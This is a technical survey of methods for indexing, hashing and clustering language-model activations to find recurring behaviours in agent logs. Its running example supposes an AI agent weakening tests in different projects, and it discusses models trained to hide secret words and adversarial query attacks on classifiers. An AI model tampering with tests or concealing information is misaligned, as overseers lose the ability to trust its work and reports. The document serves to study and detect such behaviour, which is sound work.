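On a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, the best value of λ was 0.25, and perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could search nearly 3 billion stored vectors reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens.

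The index divided the vectors into 4,096 inverted lists, searched 32 of them per query, and stored each vector as a 64-byte code. Building it for 103 million vectors took about two hours on a single processor. Computing distances from the codes instead of the full vectors worsened perplexity on validation text from 16.06 to 16.5. *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022) notes that kNN-LM repeats its search for every token it predicts. A developer who searches a log after the fact runs far fewer searches.

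Khandelwal and colleagues also tested which of the model's vectors to store. The best choice was the input to the last layer's feed-forward network (its MLP), taken after the model had rescaled it. Using the same vector before rescaling raised perplexity from 16.06 to 17.06, which removed most of the benefit. This supports applying the model's own rescaling before comparing activations, at least for predicting the next word.

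The neighbours were more than repeated phrases, since combining the model with a simple one based on short word sequences improved perplexity by only about 0.2. But kNN-LM helped most with names, facts and nearly identical sentences. Its score depended only on whether the neighbours were followed by the right word, so these results don't show that neighbouring activations come from the same behaviour.

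### HARP: searching, naming and searching again

Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent, HARP, is closer to a search from a known incident. It receives an activation without the text that produced it and has to work out what the activation represents. The 26 million activations it searches come from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and each comes with a short passage surrounding its token.

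An activation usually reflects several things at once, and the most prominent can fill the whole list of neighbours. HARP deals with this by removing one concept at a time:

1. It retrieves about ten of the activation's nearest neighbours and reads their passages.
2. It names a theme that many of them share, such as music.
3. It averages the neighbours that fit the theme, subtracts the average of some that don't, and rescales the result to length 1. This gives a direction **u** for the theme.
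4. It removes that direction from the original activation **a** by computing **a** − (**a**·**u**)**u**, an operation known as projecting out.
5. It searches again with what remains. If the theme has gone from the results, HARP accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

For example, if **a** is (3, 4) and **u** is (1, 0), projecting out **u** leaves (0, 4), so the next search depends only on the second coordinate. If a theme persists, HARP can remove three to five directions for it instead of one. In the paper's illustration, successive searches from an activation in a text about music find song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits, in that order.

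A developer could use the same loop on the billing session. The first search might return sessions about billing or Python. If the developer projects out those themes, a second search might find other sessions in which an agent weakened a test, including the JavaScript one. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not test anything like this. Projecting out "Python tests" could also remove part of the signal for tampering.

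HARP was compared with two methods that require training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation placed in its input. The SAE was trained on about a billion activations, many more than HARP's database contains.

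Concept discovery was the fullest test of the search loop. Each method received the average activation of a text and had to name the text's five main concepts. The texts were 200 summaries of bills in the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages. A language model judged the answers against the texts and against concepts that people had written. HARP covered 1.9 times as much as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. Between 24 and 31 per cent of the oracle's later concepts duplicated earlier ones, compared with under about 10 per cent for the other two methods.

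HARP at first did badly on the bills because its database contained so little legal text that none of the nearest activations matched what the bills were about. The researchers added a small set of other legal documents, and performance recovered without any training. This fix shows how easily a developer can extend an activation database, but it also gave HARP relevant material that the other methods did not receive. A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest vectors it has even when nothing relevant is in the database, so a developer needs a minimum similarity below which results don't count as matches.

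HARP also searched the database in the secret-word test, in which 20 models each hinted at a word without saying it. It made one search per prompt and guessed the word from the ten passages it retrieved. In the paper's other tests, HARP used a probe instead of searching the database. To make the probe, it wrote 25 pairs of contrasting sentences and took the difference between their activations.

| Task | Searched the database? | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
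|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a secret word | Yes | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | No | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUROC) | No | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Telling which gender a model assumes its user has | No | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Steering a model towards a concept (score out of 2) | No | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 |

The oracle guessed secrets better than HARP did, although the paper's abstract claims that HARP outperforms both alternatives. Still, a single search often recovered something the model was concealing, even though the prompts were requests such as "Hint me" that contained no clue to the secret word. However, the scoring accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame", and each model had learned to concentrate on one word. An agent that tampers with a test among hundreds of ordinary steps may leave a much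 weaker trace in its activations.

These results all come from versions of one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Language models judged concept discovery, steering and the near misses on secret words. HARP's tools handle only concepts that correspond to one or a few directions, so it could miss a behaviour that appears only in a combination of features or over several steps. Balasubramanian and Feizi don't report index recall, so some of HARP's errors may come from the index rather than the activations.

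According to HARP's instructions, an apparent theme may be several nearly identical passages from one document. The same could happen in an activation log, where the closest match to a token may well be another token from the same session. A developer should exclude the query's own session and count each remaining session once, since a recurrence requires at least two sessions.

### An index of 11 billion text chunks

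*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger index, built at Guide Labs to find the training texts most similar to a given output of Steerling-8B, the company's language model designed to be interpretable. The researchers divided a corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens into 11 billion chunks and indexed one vector for each. The index uses inverted lists and product quantization, which reduces each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. It occupies 808 gigabytes on disk, and the software loads only the lists needed for each query.

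The index had a reported recall of 96.8 per cent in the top ten when it searched 16 lists. But the 1,000 test queries were chunks already in the index, and a query counted as a success if the search returned that same chunk. That chunk is the easiest neighbour to find, because a vector is at distance zero from itself, and it is of no use in a search for repeats. The test does not measure how many of the other true neighbours the index would return.

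The stored vectors are text embeddings of 1,024 numbers each from a separate, smaller model, not activations from Steerling-8B. To search with one of Steerling's outputs, Madsen and colleagues average the model's hidden states over a chunk into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then use a small network to map this vector into the embedding space. They trained the network so that its output matches the embedding of the same chunk's text, using the loss 1 − cosine similarity.

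This translation leaves little reason to start from an activation. The target depends only on the text, so a perfect translator would return the same neighbours as embedding the output's text. Training pushes the translator to ignore any information in the activations that is missing from the text, such as an agent's reason for editing a test. The researchers describe the method as a search for similar meaning and do not claim that it finds the training texts that caused an output. Their index shows that 11 billion compressed vectors can be searched, but it is weak evidence about searching stored activations.

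An index of text embeddings, unlike an index of activations, stays valid when the developer releases a new model, and only the translator needs retraining.

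## When is hashing enough?

Unlike inverted lists and graph indexes, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) does not have to be fitted to the log before a search. The software uses a randomly chosen, fixed rule to compute a short code for each activation, then stores the activation under that code. A search examines only the activations that share the query's code. This works because LSH functions tend to give similar vectors the same code, whereas ordinary hash functions scatter them.

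Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, defines an LSH scheme as a random choice of hash function *h* such that, for any two items *x* and *y*,

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*)] = sim(*x*, *y*)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The items are fixed, and only the choice of function is random. Gionis, Indyk and Motwani (1999), in *Similarity Search in High Dimensions via Hashing*, use a looser definition with two distances and two probabilities. Pairs closer than *r*₁ must get the same code with probability at least *p*₁, and pairs farther apart than *r*₂ with probability at most *p*₂, where *r*₁ < *r*₂ and *p*₁ > *p*₂. The definition promises nothing about pairs in between. It suits a developer who can say which distance counts as a match and which is clearly irrelevant.

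Some similarity measures have no scheme that fits the first definition. Charikar proved that such a scheme can exist only if 1 − sim obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two items is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Cosine similarity violates this. If two vectors are 90 degrees apart and a third lies halfway between them, 1 − cosine is 1 for the outer pair but about 0.29 from each to the middle vector, for a sum of about 0.59. The angle between vectors does obey the inequality, and the standard scheme for activations is based on it.

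### One bit from a random hyperplane

The software draws a random vector **r**, taking each coordinate from a normal distribution. An activation **a** gets the bit 1 if **r**·**a** is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The vector **r** defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the bit records which side of it the activation is on.

Two activations **u** and **v**, separated by an angle θ, lie in a common plane. Only the part of **r** within that plane affects their bits. The normal distribution favours no direction, so this part is equally likely to point any way. The hyperplane therefore cuts the plane along a random line through the origin, and the bits differ only if that line passes between **u** and **v**. A line can take any angle within a half-turn, π, and a range of θ separates the two vectors, so

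Pr[same bit] = 1 − θ/π

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart. With **r** = (1, 2), the inner products are 11 and 10, so both bits are 1. With **r** = (1, −1), they are −1 and 1, so the bits are 0 and 1. Over many random choices of **r**, the two vectors would share about 91 per cent of their bits.

### Bits make a table, and tables make an index

A single bit only divides the log in two. Joining *k* bits into one code gives 2ᵏ possible buckets, and two activations share a bucket if all *k* bits match. This separates most unrelated activations, but also many similar ones. Two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.95 have a 90 per cent chance of sharing each bit, but only an 18 per cent chance of sharing all the bits of a 16-bit code.

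The remedy is to build several tables, each with its own random vectors, and to treat any activation that shares a bucket with the query in at least one table as a candidate. With *L* tables,

Pr[found] = 1 − [1 − (1 − θ/π)ᵏ]ᴸ

This table shows the result for 16 bits and 20 tables:

| Cosine | Angle | Same bit | Same bucket in one table | Found in 20 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.899 | 18% | 98% |
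| 0.9 | 26° | 0.856 | 8% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.795 | 2.6% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.667 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.0015% | 0.03% |

In the last row, 0.03 per cent of a billion perpendicular activations is about 305,000 false candidates per query. Reranking can remove them with about 1.25 billion multiplications, some 3,000 times fewer than an exact search, but it also requires reading 2.5 gigabytes of full vectors scattered across the drive. The hash tables need 80 gigabytes if each entry holds a 4-byte identifier, compared with 64 gigabytes for the product-quantization codes in the earlier example.

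In a real log, the number of false candidates could be much higher, because unrelated activations are rarely all perpendicular. If 1 per cent of the log had a cosine of 0.5 with the query, those 10 million activations would add about 300,000 candidates. The shared offset adds far more, because the hyperplanes all pass through the origin and rarely separate activations that are offset from it in the same direction. If every pair had a cosine of 0.99, as random pairs did on average in the base version of Qwen3-8B, 20 tables would return all but about 2,000 of a billion activations. A developer therefore has to centre the activations before hashing them.

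### What more bits or more tables would change

With this setting, the chance of finding a pair falls from 98 to 40 per cent as the cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.8, so it suits near-duplicates but often misses looser resemblance. A developer could use it to remove repeated copies from a log before clustering, or to spot a script that runs almost the same session thousands of times, although a text search could often do both. The JavaScript session in the running example is harder to find. There seems to be no published figure for the typical cosine between two sessions that share a behaviour but not a subject. If it were 0.8, a search from the billing session would have a 60 per cent chance of missing the JavaScript one.

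Using fewer bits or more tables finds more distant pairs, at a price:

| Bits | Tables | Found at 0.95 | Found at 0.8 | Found at 0.5 | False candidates in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 98% | 40% | 3% | 305,000 |
| 8 | 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 55% | 75 million |
| 32 | 20 | 49% | 1.3% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 16 | 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 14% | 1.5 million |

Gionis and colleagues worked out how the number of tables has to grow. Suppose the developer wants only about one false candidate per table from a log of *n* activations. The code then needs log(*n*)/log(1/*p*₂) bits, and *n* to the power ρ tables give a true neighbour about a 63 per cent chance of being found, where

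ρ = ln(1/*p*₁) / ln(1/*p*₂)

For a billion activations and perpendicular false candidates, *p*₂ is 0.5 and the code needs 30 bits. Finding neighbours then takes about 24 tables at a cosine of 0.95, about 950 at 0.8, and about 184,000 at 0.5. Building 184,000 tables is impractical, so finding loosely similar activations requires accepting many more false candidates or using another kind of index.

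Multi-probe search checks several buckets in each table, so it needs fewer tables and less memory. With 16 bits and 20 tables, a search could also check the 16 buckets in each table whose codes differ from the query's by one bit. The chance of finding a pair at cosine 0.8 would rise from 40 to 94 per cent without any new tables, but false candidates would rise to about 5.2 million. Flipping only the bits whose hyperplanes lie close to the query would avoid many of these. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) report that in *TENNOR*, a system for training neural networks privately, multi-probe search in one table retrieved as well as 50 separate tables. However, they were looking up neurons rather than stored activations, and they used a different family of hashes, which record the position of the largest value in a random sample of coordinates.

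*Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* presents a hash function that improves on random hyperplanes in practice. Researchers also hash vectors from inside language models to save computation. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) reviews methods that use hashing to approximate attention, and *Spectral-LSH* (2026) uses random hyperplanes to shorten prompts. These uses show that hashing such vectors is practical, but they don't establish whether vectors with matching hashes share a behaviour.

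Software can also compare the codes directly, without hash tables. Charikar notes that the share of bits on which two codes differ estimates θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two activations. With 256 bits, or 32 bytes, per activation, an estimate of a 37-degree angle would typically be off by about 4.5 degrees. The codes for a billion activations would fit in 32 gigabytes, and the software could scan them all for each query, so it would no longer miss a neighbour because a single bit differed.

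### MinHash for sets of features

A developer could also describe a session by a set instead of a vector, such as the set of all sparse autoencoder features that were active in it. The usual measure of overlap between two sets is Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

MinHash is the LSH scheme for Jaccard similarity. Charikar credits it to Broder and colleagues, who wanted to remove near-duplicate documents from AltaVista's search index. It puts all possible items in a random order and hashes each set to whichever of its items comes first. Among the items in *A* or *B*, each is equally likely to come first. The two sets get the same hash exactly when that first item belongs to both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity.

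Suppose the billing session has the features "Python", "billing", "test file" and "weakened check", and the other session has "JavaScript", "web page", "test file" and "weakened check". They share two of six distinct features, so their similarity is 1/3. If the random order puts "test file" first, both sessions get that feature as their hash, but if it puts "Python" first, their hashes differ.

The software repeats this with many random orders and divides the resulting hashes into bands. Two sets become candidates if all the hashes in at least one band match. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes the use of MinHash to remove duplicate training documents, gives the probability for *b* bands of *r* hashes and a Jaccard similarity of *s*:

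Pr[found] = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

The formula is the same as for hyperplanes, with hashes in place of bits and bands in place of tables. With 32 bands of four hashes, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has an 87 per cent chance of becoming a candidate. The two example sessions have a 33 per cent chance, and a pair at 0.1 has a 0.3 per cent chance.

Real sessions would overlap much less neatly than those in the example. If two long sessions each activate 3,000 features and share only the 30 that describe the tampering, their similarity is 30/5,970, or about 0.005, and MinHash would almost never match them. Features that respond to punctuation or ordinary code cause the opposite error. They appear in nearly every session, so they make unrelated sessions look alike. A developer would probably do better to hash each turn separately and leave out the most common features.

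Plain MinHash also ignores how strongly a feature is active. Charikar describes a version for non-negative vectors that measures similarity by dividing the sum of the smaller values at each position by the sum of the larger ones. For (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A developer could make rare features count for more by multiplying them by a larger weight before hashing.

No published work appears to apply MinHash to the features of whole sessions. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) comes fairly close, but each of its sets contains the sample inputs that activate one neuron, and its purpose is to match neurons between two networks. Kutomanov calculates that 738 hashes are enough to rank two pairs of sets correctly with 95 per cent probability if their similarities differ by 0.1, while a difference of 0.05 requires 2,951. For a fine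 ranking, it would be simpler to use MinHash to collect candidates and then compare their full lists of features.

### TOPLOC: checking for the same computation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) hashes a language model's intermediate activations to check how a provider ran the model, rather than to find recurring behaviours. A customer who pays for a particular model can't easily tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one, changed the prompt or reduced the numerical precision. With TOPLOC, the provider records a compact proof while generating the text, and a verifier who has the model can then run the same tokens through it to check the proof.

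The proof comes from the activations of the last layer:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the activation, ignoring their signs, and notes their positions.
2. It reduces the positions modulo a number chosen so that no two of them coincide.
3. It finds the polynomial, also in modular arithmetic, that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value.
4. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and the modulus.

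The result takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the saving comes from sampling one token in 32. The polynomial reduces the size further because it uses two bytes for each position and value, instead of the six needed to store them directly.

The verifier processes all the tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one, and finds the 128 largest values again. It then evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with the new values. The comparison allows small differences because different hardware gives slightly different activations for the same input. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding errors affect them least. The check compares each number's exponent, which sets its scale, and its mantissa, which holds its digits. For the common 16-bit format bf16,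 the proof passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the average and median mantissa differences stay below set limits.

These thresholds left a wide margin in the tests. At most 28 exponents differed across two types of graphics processor, one or two processors, and three implementations of attention. At least 125 differed when the verifier and provider used different models. Added instructions, the shortest of which told the model to praise tacos, changed at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or negatives. They expect small changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision was small. The method can't detect when a smaller model chose the tokens and the stated model only produced the proof.

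TOPLOC checks for the same computation, not for similar behaviour. If a short added instruction makes more than half the exponents differ, two agents that tamper with tests in different projects would fail the check, just as two unrelated sessions would. The stored codes can't be used to search a log either. Changing one of the 128 values usually changes most of the polynomial's coefficients, so similar activations get quite different codes, whereas locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) normally gives similar inputs similar codes. A developer who recomputes activations from transcripts could still use the stored codes to confirm that the replay matches the original run.

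### Binary states and runaway repetition

*Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to find recurring behaviour, but only within one session. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating nearly the same passage until they reach their length limit. To detect this, the method records whether each neuron in the model's MLP blocks is active at each token. The similarity of two tokens is the share of neurons, across all layers, that are in the same state for both.

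One study matched each token with the other token in the same output that had the most similar activations. In six open models, this highest similarity averaged about 0.85 in normal text and rose above 0.95 in loops. After the model has produced a set number of tokens, for example 400, the study's detector passes the highest similarities to a small neural network. It had an average accuracy of 95.24 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2.59 per cent, and took 0.36 milliseconds. It caught from 50 per cent of loops for Llama 2 13B to 100 per cent for one version of Vicuna.

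The loops came from a search for nonsense prompts that trigger them, so they may differ from loops in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with a simple check for repeated text, an obvious alternative when the repetition is visible in the output. Their results show that binary states preserve enough information to recognise a model returning to nearly the same state, but not that states from two different sessions would match when only the behaviour is the same.

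Binary states can be large. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, so at one bit per neuron, one token's state takes up about 57 kilobytes, seven times as much as its residual-stream activation at a single layer. But binary states suit the original scheme of Gionis and colleagues, which hashes a long string of bits by reading a few randomly chosen positions.

### An earlier search across users

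The closest precedent for matching across many sessions comes from image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can submit many slightly altered copies of an image and use the answers to find a change that fools it. Each copy may look harmless, but a series of near-duplicates is easy to notice. Chen, Carlini and Wagner believed their defence, described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), was the first to detect such attacks from the history of queries. It used a separate network to turn each query into a vector, stored the vectors temporarily and measured the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours.

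These comparisons took a lot of computation, and according to *Blacklight* (2020), the defence caught only a small share of an attack's queries because it cleared its history after every detection. *Blacklight* proposed a more scalable method, which *AdvQDet* (2024) describes as comparing each query with earlier ones from all users. The method counts the positions at which two queries' codes differ and raises an alarm if any pair is similar enough, so an attacker can't escape detection just by spreading queries over several accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this kind have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero. However, harmless queries can also look alike, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that attackers can adjust their changes to stay below the threshold.

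These systems stored codes or vectors computed from the images, not the classifier's own activations. Their task was also easier, because the attacks they were built to detect rely on sending near-duplicate images. An agent, by contrast, can tamper with tests in a thousand projects without any two of its sessions looking alike.

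## How can repeated patterns be found without a known example?

A developer with no known incident has no query to search with, so software has to organise the log first. The two main ways to do this are clustering and feature counting. Clustering groups whole activations that lie close together. Feature counting breaks each activation into a few parts, such as "Python" or "test file", and counts how many sessions contain each part.

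### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means, the clustering method behind inverted lists, needs the number of groups in advance and goes over the data many times. Exemplar Partitioning, which Rumbelow proposes, reads a stream of activations once and creates groups as it needs them:

1. The software centres a sample of activations, rescales them to length 1 and measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs. It sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances. At the first percentile, two activations count as close only if they are closer than about 99 per cent of the sampled pairs.
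2. It then reads the activations in batches and compares each one with the exemplars, which are the activations that started the existing groups. An activation joins the group of its nearest exemplar if the distance is within the threshold.
3. If no exemplar is close enough, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new group.
4. The software stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, creates no new group.

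Representing each group by a fixed exemplar avoids a problem with averages, which shift as the group grows. When Rumbelow tried running averages, they often drifted towards the overall mean, and a few very large groups took in most of the data. An exemplar also comes from a known prompt, so a reviewer can read the text behind it.

The result depends on the order in which activations arrive. Suppose the threshold is 30 degrees and four activations arrive in order, pointing at 0, 25, 50 and 40 degrees. The first starts a group and the second joins it. The third is 50 degrees from the only exemplar, so it starts a new group, which the fourth joins. The groups are {0, 25} and {50, 40}. In the reverse order, the activation at 40 degrees starts a group, those at 50 and 25 join it, and the one at 0 starts a second group.

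The choice of calibration sample also matters. With a threshold calibrated on general text, short programming problems produced only 42 to 44 groups at the three layers tested, compared with 58 to 89 for chat. Developers whose logs are mostly coding sessions should probably calibrate on the logs themselves, since otherwise very different coding behaviours may end up in the same group.

The stopping rule is a weakness in a search for rare behaviour. For one layer of a small Gemma model, the software stopped after 3.6 million activations, with 5,796 groups. A behaviour that appears at one token in ten million would have had only a 30 per cent chance of appearing by then. After stopping, the method assigns every activation to its nearest exemplar, however far away, so it would put a rare behaviour that first appeared later into an existing group. A developer could avoid this by streaming the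 entire log, or by setting aside every activation whose distance from its nearest exemplar exceeds the threshold.

Stopping early reduces the computation the method needs. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Rumbelow used for comparison was trained on 4 billion activations, about 1,100 times as many as this method used. The number of activations doesn't fully measure computation, but a developer could realistically rebuild the groups for each new version of a model.

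### Do the groups mean anything?

Rumbelow checked the groups against AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, the software used 144 labelled texts to pick the group that best separated texts containing the concept from the rest. It then tested that group on 72 new texts. The scores are average AUROCs:

| Method | How it uses the labelled texts | AUROC |
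|---|---|---|
| Probe, or difference between average activations | To fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | To pick an existing group | 0.937 |
| Word counts | To fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| Prompted language model | Not at all | 0.921 |
| SAE | To pick an existing feature | 0.911 |

Clustering beat the SAE even though AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of SAE features. But a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well, so many of these concepts must have an obvious vocabulary, which test tampering in different programming languages lacks. The right group was also picked using the labelled texts, which a developer without an example could not do. The score of 0.937 came from the best of ten configurations, and it fell to 0.832 when the exemplar replaced the group's average at the same threshold.

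To measure how much the order of the stream matters, Rumbelow built five sets of groups from shuffled data at each of three thresholds and matched the groups across sets. A simple score predicts which groups will be stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.68:

*D* = log₁₀(*n* × *c*²)

Here *n* is the number of members and *c* is their coherence, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction and falls as they spread out. The highest-scoring fifth of groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth. Rumbelow suggests setting aside groups with a low score, but this could be a mistake for a developer looking for rare behaviour. Ten activations that all point in the same direction score 1, while 1,000 activations with a coherence of 0.3 score about 1.95, so the filter would drop the group of ten first.

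In another experiment, closer to detecting unsafe behaviour, Rumbelow clustered the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and 1,176 ordinary ones, without using labels. Before instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant), 2 to 23 per cent of the harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B fell into groups with no ordinary prompts, depending on the layer. After tuning, the share reached 99 per cent at the best layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B it reached 100 per cent. Clustering the same prompts by their words and word pairs put only 27 per cent in purely harmful groups.

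The tuned models' activations separated harmful from ordinary requests far better than vocabulary did. The conditions were favourable, though, because half the prompts were harmful and the two halves came from different datasets, which may differ in style as well as content. The groups also reflected what the user asked rather than what the model did. Of the 78 harmful prompts that Llama answered, 75 were still in groups containing only harmful prompts, as were 32 of the 34 that Gemma answered. A developer who found such a group in a log would still have to read the replies to learn how the model responded.

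Exemplars can also link groups across models, whose activations can't be compared directly. The software takes the prompt behind a group's exemplar in one model and finds which group it falls into in the other. It then takes that group's exemplar prompt and finds which group it falls into in the first model. At the best layers, this led back to the original group for 25 of Gemma's 37 purely harmful groups, compared with about three by chance. A developer could use the same method to transfer a library of groups to a new model version.

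### The hidden-word test

The hidden-word test comes closest to finding an unknown pattern. It used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hide a different word, much like the models in HARP's secret-word test. For each version, Rumbelow clustered activations from 500 conversations, taken only at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply. The original model then processed the same conversations, and any cluster that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original became a candidate.

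The software interpreted each candidate by listing the words in the model's vocabulary whose embeddings were closest to the group's average. In 17 of the 21 versions, some candidate had the secret word among its top four. In two more, the top words were clearly related, such as "novels" for "book". Rumbelow already knew the secret words when choosing the best candidate in each of these 19 versions. An automatic rule that looked only at the two groups with the largest excess of activations from the trained version found the word in 13 versions. The words it missed were sometimes in small groups, such as the one for "cloud", which had only five members.

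Giving the decoded words to another model that was trying to guess the secret improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon", but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the rule had picked a group that decoded as "Sure" and "OK".

Much of the filtering came from comparison with the original model. A developer looking for a fault that has existed since release has no clean model to compare with. The same method could work for a fault that arrived with an update. The developer would run the old and new versions on the same conversations and inspect the groups that only the new one reaches.

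### A tree of 2,048 groups

Ordinary k-means also produces readable groups. An informal experiment from 2026 applied it to nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each token of general web text, code and other documents. The software learned 64 groups from a sample of a million activations, then split every group in two in each of five rounds, producing 2,048 groups. It then assigned the remaining activations to the resulting tree of groups.

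To test whether the groups were coherent, the experimenter showed a language model two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single group, and each snippet in the other came from a different group. The language model identified the single-group set about 97 per cent of the time. With features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place of groups, it succeeded about 79 per cent of the time.

The experimenter also noted that this comparison may be unfair because it used only the 20 strongest examples of each group or feature. A top-level group had about 161,000 candidates, so its 20 examples were the most typical 0.01 per cent. An SAE feature had about 39, so its 20 examples made up half of everything it responded to, including weak cases. The judge also saw only the centre of each group, and a group with a clear centre can still be muddled at its edge.

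A group can be coherent without being useful. The top-level groups included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes. Further down, the tree had separate groups for the word "in" after a verb, "in" in medical text and "in" at the start of a sentence. Some splits had no clear meaning, with "is" and "was" on both sides. A developer who ran this method on a log of agent sessions would get a large catalogue of words and grammar, and would have to search through it for any behaviours.

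### Why clustering favours the obvious

Rumbelow's explanation is that an activation combines several properties with different strengths, and two activations are close when they share the strong ones. Coarse groups therefore reflect the strongest property. Finer groups split each coarse group by the next strongest property, and so on, so the number of groups multiplies. A small experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red" confirmed this pattern. A coarse threshold gave one group for each final colour, and a finer one gave one for each pair of colours. When yellow appeared only as the first colour, no threshold produced a group for yellow alone.

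In the running example, the language and subject of the code probably affect the activations more than the agent's weakening of a test does. Suppose a log covers 20 programming languages and 50 subjects. Clustering finely enough to separate tampering from honest work within each combination would produce 2,000 groups, with tampering spread across 1,000 of them. The billing session and the JavaScript session would land in different groups, even though the software had detected what they had in common.

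Choosing which tokens to take activations from can reduce the problem. The experiments with harmful prompts and hidden words both used activations from the end of a prompt or from fixed formatting tokens. This removes much of the variation due to grammar, but the activations still vary with the subject of the conversation.

### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around the multiplication. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation **x** into a long list of feature strengths **z**, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

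**z** = σ(**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = **W**_d**z** + **b**_d

The matrices **W** and offsets **b** are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. The list is usually much longer than the activation, but training forces most of its entries to be zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways to do this. One keeps only the *K* largest entries. The other adds a penalty to the training loss:

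loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Each feature corresponds to one column of **W**_d, which is a direction in activation space, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable concept.

For example, suppose the features are perpendicular and of equal length. The activation from the billing session is 3 × "Python" + 1 × "weakened check", and the activation from the other session is 4 × "JavaScript" + 1 × "weakened check". Their cosine similarity is only about 0.08, so clustering would keep them apart. But a count of the feature "weakened check" would include both sessions, because both activations contain it.

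This works only if the SAE has learned such a feature, which depends on its training data and size. Peng and colleagues point to disappointing results in detecting known concepts. For example, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the activations themselves. This is expected, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. They argue that SAEs are better suited to unknown concepts, because an SAE supplies a long list of candidates before anyone has said what to look for, whereas a probe needs the concept first.

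### Counting features across documents

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applies this to large collections of text. The researchers ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features. They kept each feature's highest value at any token, so that a brief event in a long document would still register. Each document is then represented by one long vector, in which each position has a written description.

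To compare two collections, the software calculates the share of documents in each collection in which a given feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. If a "weakened check" feature was active in 3 per cent of sessions before an update and 9 per cent after it, the difference would be 6 percentage points. A language model writes new descriptions for the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A second model checks each hypothesis against the documents. In a comparison with nine other leading models, for example, Grok-4 asked for clarification and offered further help unusually often.

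The researchers ignored differences below 3 points. They would therefore miss a fault that went from appearing in no sessions to appearing in one in a thousand, because that increase is far below the limit. Lowering the limit would let in many more chance differences, since there are tens of thousands of features to compare.

The alternative to the SAE method is to have a language model read the documents and propose differences directly, but this used about two to eight times as many tokens. In the comparisons among many models, the SAE method needed 3.5 million tokens, while the two alternatives needed 25.3 and 27.5 million. The SAE method uses fewer tokens mostly because it computes each document's features once and reuses them, while a language model has to read the documents again for every comparison.

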